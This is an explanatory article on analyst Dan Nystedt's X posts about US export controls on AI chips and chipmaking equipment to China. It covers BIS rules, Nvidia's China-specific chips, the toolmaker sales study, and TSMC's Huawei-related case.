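# Dan Nystedt's coverage of US export controls on AI chips to China

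## Who is Dan Nystedt, and what does he add to the news on chip controls?

Dan Nystedt is a financial analyst and former journalist who lives in Taiwan and posts on X, in English, about semiconductors and the Taiwanese companies that make them. Since 2018 the US government has tightened its limits on the advanced chips and chipmaking machines that Chinese buyers can get. Some of his posts cover how those limits affect companies such as Nvidia, the California firm that designs many of the processors used for AI, and TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the foundry, or contract chipmaker, that manufactures them. Most of the surviving posts relay other people's reporting, and only a few contain his own judgement.

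Dan Nystedt is vice president of research at TriOrient Investments, a private institutional investor that has worked in Asian markets since 2010. insideHPC's *Taiwan-Based Analyst Dan Nystedt Talks East-West Tech Tensions*, the notice for a podcast he recorded in November 2025, gives that title and describes him as fluent in Chinese. TriOrient's president, Chris Cottorone, described the firm in AmCham Taiwan's *Meet Chris Cottorone of TriOrient Investments* (2025), an interview for the American Chamber of Commerce's magazine. He said it was a single-family office, which invests one family's money, and that it puts preserving capital ahead of quick profit and prefers stable investments in Taiwan. Cottorone said his working day began at three in the morning with a research team whose market reports were due by seven, and later included visits to companies the fund might invest in.

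Before that, Nystedt covered technology companies in Asia. His byline page at IT World Canada, a trade news site, lists stories from the mid-2000s about Intel dropping its "Intel Inside" slogan, Taiwan's plan to become a testing ground for the WiMax wireless broadband standard, and Samsung's guilty plea and $300 million penalty for fixing memory chip prices. Each is a short news item with an announcement, a figure and the name of its source, and his posts on X keep much of that format.

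### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. When a company applies for a licence, BIS judges the application on its merits for some goods, but for others it starts by presuming it will refuse.

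BIS's Commerce Control List describes controlled goods, many of them "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS believes are acting, or might act, against US security or foreign policy, and a supplier needs a licence to send them controlled goods. A listed company can sell part of its business to an owner that isn't listed, which can free that business from the restrictions. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, which sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, so Honor could resume dealing with American suppliers.

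Neither list would have much effect in Taiwan if US law covered only goods leaving American ports. An AI processor that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan can be shipped to a buyer in Shanghai without passing through the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings that chip under US law by extending US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the legal text as of November 2024, contains several such rules, including one for advanced computing.

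A foreign-made chip meets the production test if it is the "direct product" of certain kinds of US-controlled technology or software. It also meets the test if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself the direct product of US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines. The Nvidia chip meets the test both ways, because its design is American and TSMC's plants use American machines.

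Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* says the rule covers finished products that use "a certain amount" of US technology. This is looser than the legal text, which sets no minimum for a direct product, so one essential US machine is enough to trigger the rule. That is why the rule reaches so far into Taiwan, where a foundry could buy most of its equipment from Japan and the Netherlands and still fall under it.

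The advanced computing rule also depends on the kind of chip. It covers processors that exceed BIS's limits on computing power, as well as computers that contain them. BIS has changed those limits more than once. A simple washing machine controller might be made with American tools and still fall outside this rule.

China is on the rule's list of destinations, but the rule also covers chips going anywhere else in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore can't avoid the rule by ordering from there. The rule applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the destination, a standard that, as the Congressional Research Service points out, limits companies' responsibility for where their exports end up.

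A chip that meets all these conditions is "subject to" the US export regulations, but that alone doesn't ban its export. Many goods under the regulations need no licence, and some that do need one qualify for an exception. An advanced AI processor bound for Shanghai, though, normally needs a licence from BIS. Shipping without a required licence breaks US law, even if neither the goods nor the factory was ever on US soil.

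Another branch of the rule depends almost entirely on who the customer is, rather than how powerful the chip is. In 2020 BIS extended its reach to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Under the current Entity List branch, it is enough for a specially marked company on the list to be the purchaser, the end user or an intermediary in the deal. The branch covers both finished and unfinished wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries make many chips at once. TSMC moved quickly to cut Huawei off, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. In December 2024 BIS added further foreign direct product rules, aimed at the ability to produce advanced chips, and put new controls on some high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors need.

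US export rules therefore take much of their effect in Taiwan, where TSMC alone has more than 90 percent of the world's capacity for making advanced chips, by the institute's figure. The effect on other Taiwanese firms has been modest. Most of them either make products that fall below the limits or have permission to continue, the institute found, and Taiwan's exports to China grew in the years after the first restrictions, perhaps partly because Chinese firms were stockpiling. Effects this uneven are easier to see in one supplier's orders or one executive's remark to a local reporter, usually in Chinese, than in national totals.

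They also go out of date fast. The institute's article, written soon after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, described TSMC's permission to keep supplying its own plants in China as permanent. By September of that year, The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) was reporting a US rule of 29 August that would require Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to ship equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries, with a similar restriction on TSMC. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how, four months later, new licensing reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 processor to China. Nystedt's daily summaries of the Taiwanese papers are clearly useful for following such changes.

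### From a Chinese-language report to a post on X

In a typical post, Nystedt summarises one report, often from the Taiwanese press, in a few sentences. He keeps the figures, adds the stock tickers of the companies involved, and links to the original. When the report is too long for one post, he continues in a numbered thread. The tickers help foreign readers, who may know a Taiwanese supplier only by its ticker, and the link lets anyone who reads Chinese or has a translation tool check the summary.

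Nystedt's June 2025 thread on TSMC's Arizona plant is a fair example of what his method can do, though it covers manufacturing rather than export controls. It links to a Chinese-language report, and its most important fact is that wafers made in Arizona go back to Taiwan for packaging, the stage when a manufacturer cuts out the chips, mounts them and wires them up. Packaging an AI processor is difficult because the processor has to sit right beside its high-bandwidth memory, with very dense connections between them. TSMC calls its method for this CoWoS.

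A chip "made in Arizona" was not finished there, though an English reader who had followed only the American announcements could easily have believed it was. Taiwanese coverage explained why, and TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese research firm with an English news service, summarised some of it in the same month. TSMC had signed a preliminary agreement in October 2024 with Amkor, a packaging company, to package chips in Arizona, but according to the newspaper *Liberty Times* the capacity was not ready. Taiwan's Central News Agency had reported that building such a plant could take at least four years, partly because the United States lacked facilities for one preparatory step, adding the metal bumps that connect a chip to its base, and partly because a supply chain for packaging materials would also be needed.

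TrendForce's summary also shows that Nystedt is not the only way to follow the Chinese-language press. He offers speed, a steady selection of stories and a format short enough to read on a phone, but for many purposes a reader could get the same facts elsewhere.

Later reporting supported the thread's central fact. In October 2025, I-Connect007's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Chips Made in Arizona Still Head to Taiwan* (2025), drawing on the technology site The Register, reported that Nvidia still depended heavily on Taiwan to complete its newest processors. The timing of production is less certain. TrendForce's *AMD CEO Says TSMC Arizona Chips Cost Up to 20% More* (2025) reported that Lisa Su, the chief executive of Nvidia's rival AMD, said in July that AMD expected its first batch of chips from Arizona by the end of the year. Nvidia held its ceremony for the first Blackwell wafer made in the United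 States on 17 October, and NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* presented it as the sign that Blackwell, its processor line of the time, had reached volume production. Both statements came after the thread. The June report is therefore good evidence for the route the chips take, but weaker evidence for whose chips were ready and when.

### Relayed reports and his own comments

Readers therefore need to know whose claims a given post contains. From here on, a relayed report is a post in which Nystedt passes on a news story, a company filing or a study without giving his own judgement. An own comment is a post, or part of one, in which he states his own inference or opinion. The Arizona thread is valuable as a relayed report. The Taiwanese newspaper deserves the credit for any correct numbers it found and is responsible for any errors.

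Other outlets easily lose this distinction. *TSMC Arizona chips being flown back to TSMC in Taiwan*, published by the English-language hardware site TweakTown, used one of Nystedt's posts as its source and called him an "insider". But the information in the post came from the president of Eva Airways, a Taiwanese airline, who saw a new opportunity for air cargo in the flights that carry chips from Arizona to Taiwan for testing and packaging. Nystedt noticed the remark and put it into English, which doesn't make him an insider at TSMC. TweakTown also predicted that the flights would matter less as TSMC built more in the United States, and a hurried reader could attribute that prediction to Nystedt too.

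In its notice, insideHPC recommends Nystedt for "insightful commentary". That may well be a fair description of the podcast and of posts that are now inaccessible, but most of the posts that remain contain no commentary. His choice of stories shapes what his followers hear about, but it doesn't show what he thinks. An analyst may share a report that a control is failing because he agrees with it, because he doubts it, or because it will move a share price that morning.

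Little of Nystedt's record is readable today, because his posts survive mainly in partial archives. One archive lists 123 posts but displays only some of them, and other copies break off mid-sentence. The missing text may be where he named his source, and without it a newspaper's claim looks like his own. A smaller problem is that the archive of 123 posts gives the date of the news story, which is not always the day he posted, so readers can't use it to tell whether he was a day ahead of another outlet or a day behind. With so many gaps, nobody can work out from these archives what share of his posts were his own comments, or conclude that he ignored a subject because no post about it turns up.

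## What did he report about the US rules and Nvidia's chips for China?

Five of Nystedt's recovered posts, dated from October 2023 to January 2026, cover the limits on Nvidia's sales to China and their side effects. All five relay other people's reports. Twice, BIS set a limit on chip exports, Nvidia designed a chip to fall just under it, and BIS then tightened the limit.

### October 2022: the A800 and H800

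On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced controls that stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. For Nvidia, these were the A100, then its main AI processor, and its successor, the H100. A partial disclosure of the policy on 1 September had caused weeks of confusion about what the government intended, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

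The rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds, according to *Wafer Wars* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. First, the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Second, the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Communication speed matters because companies train a large AI model on thousands of processors that have to keep swapping results. The A100 met both thresholds. It performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

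Nvidia needed to get below only one of the rule's limits, so it slowed the A100's links, kept its calculating speed, and called the result the A800. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* reported that the links were cut to 400 gigabytes a second. Reuters learned of the chip because Chinese computer sellers were already advertising machines that contained it. Lee's (2022) *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* included Nvidia's confirmation a month after the rule came out. Nvidia said production had begun in the third quarter, so the chip was ready within weeks of the rule at the latest.

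The H800, a version of the H100 with the same kind of cut, followed in March 2023, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Nvidia has three more AI chips for China, circumventing US bans again*. SemiAnalysis judged that the two chips performed almost as well as the originals in real AI work and that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. If that is right, the 2022 rule required some engineering work from Nvidia but had very little effect on its Chinese customers.

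None of Nystedt's recovered posts covers the October 2022 rule or the two chips Nvidia made to fit it.

### October 2023: the list of chips and the new arithmetic

BIS replaced the rule on 17 October 2023. Nvidia listed the affected products in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Nystedt posted the list on X: the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. He also reported that the controls now extended to more countries.

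HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports* confirms the list, naming the same seven chips from the filing and repeating Nvidia's warning that the list was not complete. It also gives the added destinations, which came from three of BIS's country groups and included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam but not Israel. Many readers were surprised to see the RTX 4090, a graphics card Nvidia sold to gamers, on the list.

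BIS had given companies until November, but within a week, on 23 October, the government told Nvidia that the controls on some of its chips applied at once. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported that the order covered data-centre products scoring 4,800 or more, and named the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The order left out two chips on Nystedt's list, the RTX 4090 and the L40. The RTX 4090 is fast enough but isn't a data-centre product, and the L40 is a data-centre product that scores only about 2,900. Nystedt's list correctly showed what the rule covered, but a trader who used it to work out when sales would stop would have been weeks late on five of the seven chips.

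The new rule dropped the link-speed test, which had let the A800 and H800 through. BIS replaced it with two measures, total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is the calculation score from 2022, and performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

Multiplying by the number of bits stops a company from getting a lower result by quoting a different kind of operation. A chip that does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second can typically do about 296 trillion 8-bit ones, and both come to 2,368. Without the density measure, a company could sell four small, fast chips, each below the limit, to do the work of one large chip above it.

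A data-centre chip falls under the October 2023 rule if it meets any one of these descriptions:

- a score of 4,800 or more;
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92;
- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6;
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

For the last two groups, BIS let a seller notify it in advance and wait for an answer instead of applying for a full licence.

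Within weeks, SemiAnalysis had specifications for three new Nvidia chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The comparison below between these and the chips on Nystedt's list uses figures for dense calculation, the kind BIS counts.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | Total processing performance | Performance density | Under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | covered |
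| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | covered |
| L40 | 181 | about 2,900 | 4.8 | covered, lower band |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | not covered |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 3.1 | not covered |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 5.2 | not covered |

Each of the three new chips falls just under a different threshold. The H20's score is 32 points short of 2,400. The L20's density is just below 3.2, and the L2 would have been far too dense if its score had reached 1,600. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Fierce Electronics quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line on peak performance and performance density". Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* made much the same point with a chart of the permitted zone, and stressed that chips inside the zone complied with the rules.

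The density limit also explains the H20's odd design. The chip uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die with most of its computing power disabled. A die smaller than 740 square millimetres with the same score would have exceeded the 3.2 limit, so Nvidia had to put a slow processor on a very large and expensive piece of silicon.

But Nvidia slowed only the H20's calculations. Tom's Hardware listed the chip's links at 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the A800's speed and well above the 2022 rule's threshold. BIS had stopped counting link speed, so Nvidia no longer had any reason to limit it.

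*All In* (2023), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies the Chinese economy, interpreted the October 2023 package as telling chip designers "don't even bother" making a fast processor for China, because the rules will catch up. Nvidia evidently made the H20 anyway, and the rules caught up with it after about a year and a half. The package also added two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, to the Entity List with their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all. BIS marked their entries so that the foreign direct product rule applies, which means a foundry in Taiwan would need a licence to make their chips.

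### 2025: three tiers, and a ban that lasted three months

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the controls to nearly the whole world with a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Taiwan, could buy AI chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred, and all other countries faced limits on quantity. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule. According to Fortune (2025), Donald Trump might revoke it, but he might also come to like licences as leverage in negotiations with second-tier countries.

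In April 2025 Nystedt relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to drop the rule's tiers. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

The policy on China itself was getting stricter. On 14 April the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need an export licence for the indefinite future. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* quotes the company's filing, in which the requirement also covers any chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China.

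The government was now looking at the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can read from the memory beside it, though neither the chip's score nor the 2,400 line had changed. When a language model writes an answer, the processor has to read the model's stored numbers again for each new piece of text, so it often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. The H20 has fast memory and full-speed links, which make it much better at this job than its score of 2,368 suggests. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) added a political reason, saying that people in Washington were alarmed after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, got strong results from less powerful chips.

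In *The H20 Problem*, published shortly before, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that BIS needed no new rule because some H20 exports already broke its restrictions on supercomputers in China. IFP said BIS only had to send Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular product needs a licence. Nvidia disclosed the government's notice so soon after publication that IFP added a note calling its first recommendation unnecessary.

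The H20 ban, as most coverage calls it, was formally a licence requirement, but sales still stopped. Nvidia first expected a $5.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer deliver. The final charge was $4.5 billion, Fortune (2025) reported in June.

The government then reversed its position. In mid-July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on Chinese state television that H20 sales would resume. Nvidia's blog post said only that the government had "assured Nvidia that licenses will be granted" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. BIS had issued no regulation requiring the payment, as Nvidia told investors later that month.

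In a July 2025 thread, Nystedt reported that Samsung's semiconductor profit had fallen by 94%, partly because of the US ban on Nvidia's H20 chip. Samsung is one of three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, and every H20 needs a lot of it, so the ban affected the Korean company almost immediately. The July reversal of the ban came too late to help these results, which covered April to June.

The 94% figure is correct, since Samsung's chip division made 0.4 trillion won in the quarter, down from about 6.45 trillion a year before. The H20 ban was among the causes, but Samsung also wrote down the value of unsold stock. In its own explanation, the company referred to US restrictions on advanced AI chips for China in general, including their effect on its foundry business, which doesn't make the H20. The thread is good evidence that the ban hurt Samsung, but it doesn't show how much of the 94%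 fall came from the H20.

In August Nystedt passed on Nvidia's reassurances to Chinese customers. By then Beijing had become an obstacle for the company too. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden means of access or control.

The customers or their government seem not to have been persuaded. Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to buyers in China in the quarter to the end of July, and its sales to customers with a billing address there fell to $2.8 billion from $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). Billing addresses are a poor guide to where chips go, though, so a figure for "China revenue" in a short post can mislead. Sales billed to Singapore rose by 80% to $10.1 billion in the same quarter, but Nvidia says the goods almost always go elsewhere and that American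 customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there.

### 2026: the H200, approved in Washington and stopped at Chinese customs

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 6.7 times as many as the H20's 296 trillion. Tom's Hardware put the ratio at about six. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gave 13, but its figure for the H200, 3,958 trillion, assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and its figure for the H20 doesn't. Without sparsity, the H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, the same as that of the H100, which the United States had kept out of China since 2022.

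The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that BIS would review licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule set limits of 21,000 for total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth. BIS had learned from the H20 to include memory in the test, but it set the limit high enough for both chips to qualify for this review.

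In a January post, Nystedt passed on news of the approval and two of its conditions. The first requires an independent US laboratory to test the chips before they go to China. The second requires the seller to show that the exports won't leave American customers short, and it limits China to half the volume that goes to US buyers.

The supply condition matters because TSMC can make only so many advanced chips. TechInsights put possible Chinese demand at $40 billion to $50 billion and expected the new orders to compete directly with those of existing customers. It also thought this shortage might let Nvidia raise prices enough to pass the US government's 25% share on to buyers.

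The US government collects that share as an import duty. An H200 made in Taiwan could once have gone straight to Shanghai, but under the new arrangement it has to enter the United States first, where the government inspects it and charges the 25%. Charging the duty on import also avoids the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

In the same week, Chinese authorities told customs agents not to let Nvidia's H200 chips into the country, according to three people briefed on the matter who were cited in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*. Officials also called in Chinese technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless they had to. One source described the wording as "basically a ban for now". Beijing's reasons were unclear to the people who reported its instructions. It may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or gain something in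 trade talks.

US approval was therefore only part of what mattered to investors. None of Nystedt's recovered posts on the H200 dates from after January 2026, but the situation kept changing for months. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that on 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told a congressional committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. The next day Nvidia announced a licence for a small number. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) noted that the company still excluded China's data centres from its sales forecast, which was probably a better guide to its expectations than the announcement.

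In Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026), Huang told a press conference in March that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China" and was restarting H200 production, a more hopeful outlook than a couple of weeks before. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* cited reports that Beijing had relented, and that Washington might now cap the number each Chinese company could buy.

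By 15 May, the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). Beijing's security concerns and the export conditions were holding up the trade. That information is nearly seven months old in December 2026, and both governments had reversed themselves in less time than that, so it doesn't show whether any H200s have reached China since. In its February memo on the new licensing, the Institute for Security and Technology thought US policy had not established what end state the controls were meant to achieve or how the United States would measure success.

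## What did he report about equipment makers and Taiwanese firms?

Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's processors can try to make their own, but most of the machines they need come from abroad. In October 2025 Nystedt posted about a congressional study of the companies that sell those machines to China, but he attributed one of its main figures to the wrong group of companies. That is his only recovered post about equipment makers. None of his recovered posts covers the main export control cases in Taiwan, which run from a 2023 inquiry into building contractors to criminal charges in August 2026.

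### Five toolmakers and three governments

Making a chip takes more than a hundred different machines. Five companies sell an estimated 80 to 85 percent of this equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The estimate comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, whose study Nystedt relayed. It is a bipartisan committee of the US House of Representatives that investigates threats from the Chinese Communist Party.

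ASML is the most important equipment maker for AI chips. It has about 83% of the market for lithography machines, which use light to print a circuit's pattern on a wafer. Its best models use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has kept those out of China. Chinese plants instead use older deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which shine light of a longer wavelength through a film of water. A plant can print finer lines with these machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and spoils more chips. In testimony to Congress for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Ball (2025) said China depended on this equipment for all its advanced AI chips, including Huawei's, and for the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

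The United States began restricting sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, but it needed Dutch and Japanese help to make the restrictions work. In late January 2023 it reached a deal with both governments. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because the three sides had not yet settled some of the details.

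Each ally then wrote its own rules. Japan's took effect in July 2023. The Dutch government announced its rules that summer, and by the end of the year they had stopped exports to China of ASML's three most advanced immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. In September 2024 the Dutch extended their licensing to two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The United States already required a licence to export those to certain advanced Chinese plants, so Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* described the change as the Dutch taking the decision back. From April 2025 the Dutch rules also covered more measuring and inspection equipment.

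The US could have used the foreign direct product rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron. When it applied the rule to chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Dutch and Japanese law therefore governs most of what the two companies sell to China.

The NXT:1980i is the biggest gap in these rules. It is suited to making ordinary 28-nanometre chips, which the controls don't restrict, but a plant can also use it to make 7-nanometre chips, the kind Huawei designs for AI. According to Ball, the Dutch let certain Chinese firms buy it for older chips, and the machines then go into storage or move to more advanced production lines. The House committee found that Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that access to older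 machines has let Chinese chipmakers expand far faster than US policymakers expected.

### The committee's numbers, and the one Nystedt got wrong

The committee asked all five toolmakers for their sales records. It found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the companies' products and services in 2024, or 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue. Purchases had grown by 66% in two years, so the 2022 figure must have been about $23 billion. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of the 2024 revenue from China.

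China bought heavily from ASML the machines it was still allowed to have. Its share of ASML's immersion machine sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. In 2024, China bought 59% of all the lithography machines ASML sold but accounted for only 36% of revenue, because the extreme ultraviolet machines that other countries buy cost much more.

Some of the toolmakers gave the committee a less alarming explanation for the growth. They said customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, which freed capacity to ship Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. This could explain part of the increase, but not why Chinese buyers placed so many new orders for the 1980i.

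In an October 2025 post relaying a report, Nystedt wrote that 45% of the non-US toolmakers' revenue from China came from restricted companies. But the committee's 45% figure, which is for 2022 to 2024 combined, covers two American toolmakers, KLA and Lam, as well as ASML and Tokyo Electron. The committee left out the fifth toolmaker, Applied Materials, because that company's data used an earlier version of the restricted lists and didn't include affiliates of the listed companies. The mistake is easy to make because the figure appears under a finding that begins "Non-U.S. Toolmakers".

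The number may be close for the two foreign companies. Restricted companies provided 47% of Tokyo Electron's China revenue in 2023 and 51% in 2024. But foreign and American toolmakers hardly differed in how much of their revenue came from restricted companies, though a reader of the post would think the figure showed them behaving differently. In 2024 restricted companies provided 19% of the worldwide revenue of ASML and Tokyo Electron, and 20% of that of KLA and Lam. Lam got 59% of its China revenue from them, a larger share than Tokyo Electron did.

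The word "restricted" can also mislead, because the committee counted any company that was on one of three US government lists by February 2025, along with its known affiliates. Only the Entity List requires a licence for exports. The other two limit American investment and identify companies with links to China's military. The committee also counted sales made before the buyer was on any list. SwaySure, a Chinese memory chip company that was a leading customer of all five toolmakers, joined the Entity List in December 2024, so a machine it bought in spring 2024 would still count toward the 45%. The committee said it was not accusing any toolmaker of breaking the law.

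American and foreign toolmakers differ greatly in how much they sell to companies that were already under US restrictions when they bought. In 2024, the three American companies together sold these buyers $786 million of equipment, while Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML sold $2.98 billion. Since 2022, the American total had fallen by 56% and the foreign total had more than tripled. These figures support the committee's complaint about unequal rules, and including them would have made Nystedt's post more accurate.

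They don't show that American controls were strict. BIS put SMIC, China's largest foundry, on the Entity List in December 2020, but its default was to refuse licences only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. One toolmaker, which the committee doesn't name, applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates over the next four years. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were still pending or had been returned to the company without a decision. The approved equipment was very probably for older chips.

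Buyers can also get around a list by using a company that isn't on it. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million, while its total sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspected that new Chinese firms were buying what the listed ones could not.

For this reason the committee wants controls that cover all of China, extend to equipment for less advanced chips and apply equally to American, Dutch and Japanese sellers. If the allies refuse, it wants BIS to use the foreign direct product rule against their companies. Critics usually object that a wider ban would push China to build its own machines sooner. The committee replies that China has been trying to do that since at least 2015 and may already be spending as much as its toolmakers can absorb. Chinese toolmakers' share of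 their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. State funding and foreign controls were both growing during that time, so the increase is consistent with either argument.

The committee was arguing for tighter rules, and most of its sales figures come from company documents that outsiders can't see. But the toolmakers saw summaries of the findings before publication and could dispute them, so the totals are probably sound.

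### What Taiwanese firms had to do, and what they did

Taiwanese firms have to follow two sets of rules, American and Taiwanese, and for years the Taiwanese rules asked much less of them.

In October 2023 Taiwan's economy ministry questioned four contractors after Bloomberg reported that they were helping to build chip plants linked to Huawei. SecurityWeek named them as Topco Scientific, L&K Engineering, United Integrated Services and Cica-Huntek. They could be fined up to T$25 million (about US$800,000) if they went beyond the investment plans that Taipei had approved, according to TechCentral. The minister described their work as low-end, such as handling waste water. But according to OODA Loop's summary of the investigation, Cica-Huntek had advertised online that two of the chipmakers had hired it to install their chemical supply systems, and it later took the notice down. By June 2025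 Taiwanese officials had taken no significant action against the four, according to *U.S.-China Tech Fight Widens After Taiwan Blacklists Huawei* (2025), a Bloomberg story on SupplyChainBrain.

TSMC's case was far more serious. Since September 2020 US rules had barred it from making chips for Huawei without a licence, and it said it had supplied none since then. In October 2024 TSMC told the US government that one of its chips might have reached Huawei anyway. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, had discovered the problem when it took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found TSMC's technology inside, according to Reuters' sources cited by SiliconANGLE (2024).

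A Taiwanese official said in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) that TSMC had stopped supplying the customer involved that month. The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Researchers later estimated that TSMC had unknowingly made 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that go into a finished processor) for Huawei through an intermediary.

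The US Commerce Department then sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain AI chips to Chinese customers from 11 November. The Express Tribune's *US orders Taiwan Semiconductor to stop advanced chip shipments to China* (2024), a Reuters story, said the order covered designs of 7 nanometres or more advanced. TechNode (2024) reported that TSMC emailed its Chinese AI customers to say it would suspend all production for them at that level. Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, cited a Reuters report that TSMC might be fined $1 billion or more.

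In its next annual report, TSMC warned that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the finished products, as quoted in OODA Loop's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips*. This is true of any foundry, but a chip's design could give a foundry some warning. One of the reports that SiliconANGLE summarised said TSMC had told US officials about an order for a processor resembling the 910B.

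The next American decision concerned TSMC's plant in Nanjing, in eastern China, which could receive US equipment without a licence for each shipment under a standing permission called validated end-user status. In late August 2025 BIS ended the same arrangement, which it called a "loophole", for other foreign chipmakers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025). Days later BIS told TSMC that the plant's permission would end on 31 December, according to The Japan Times (2025).

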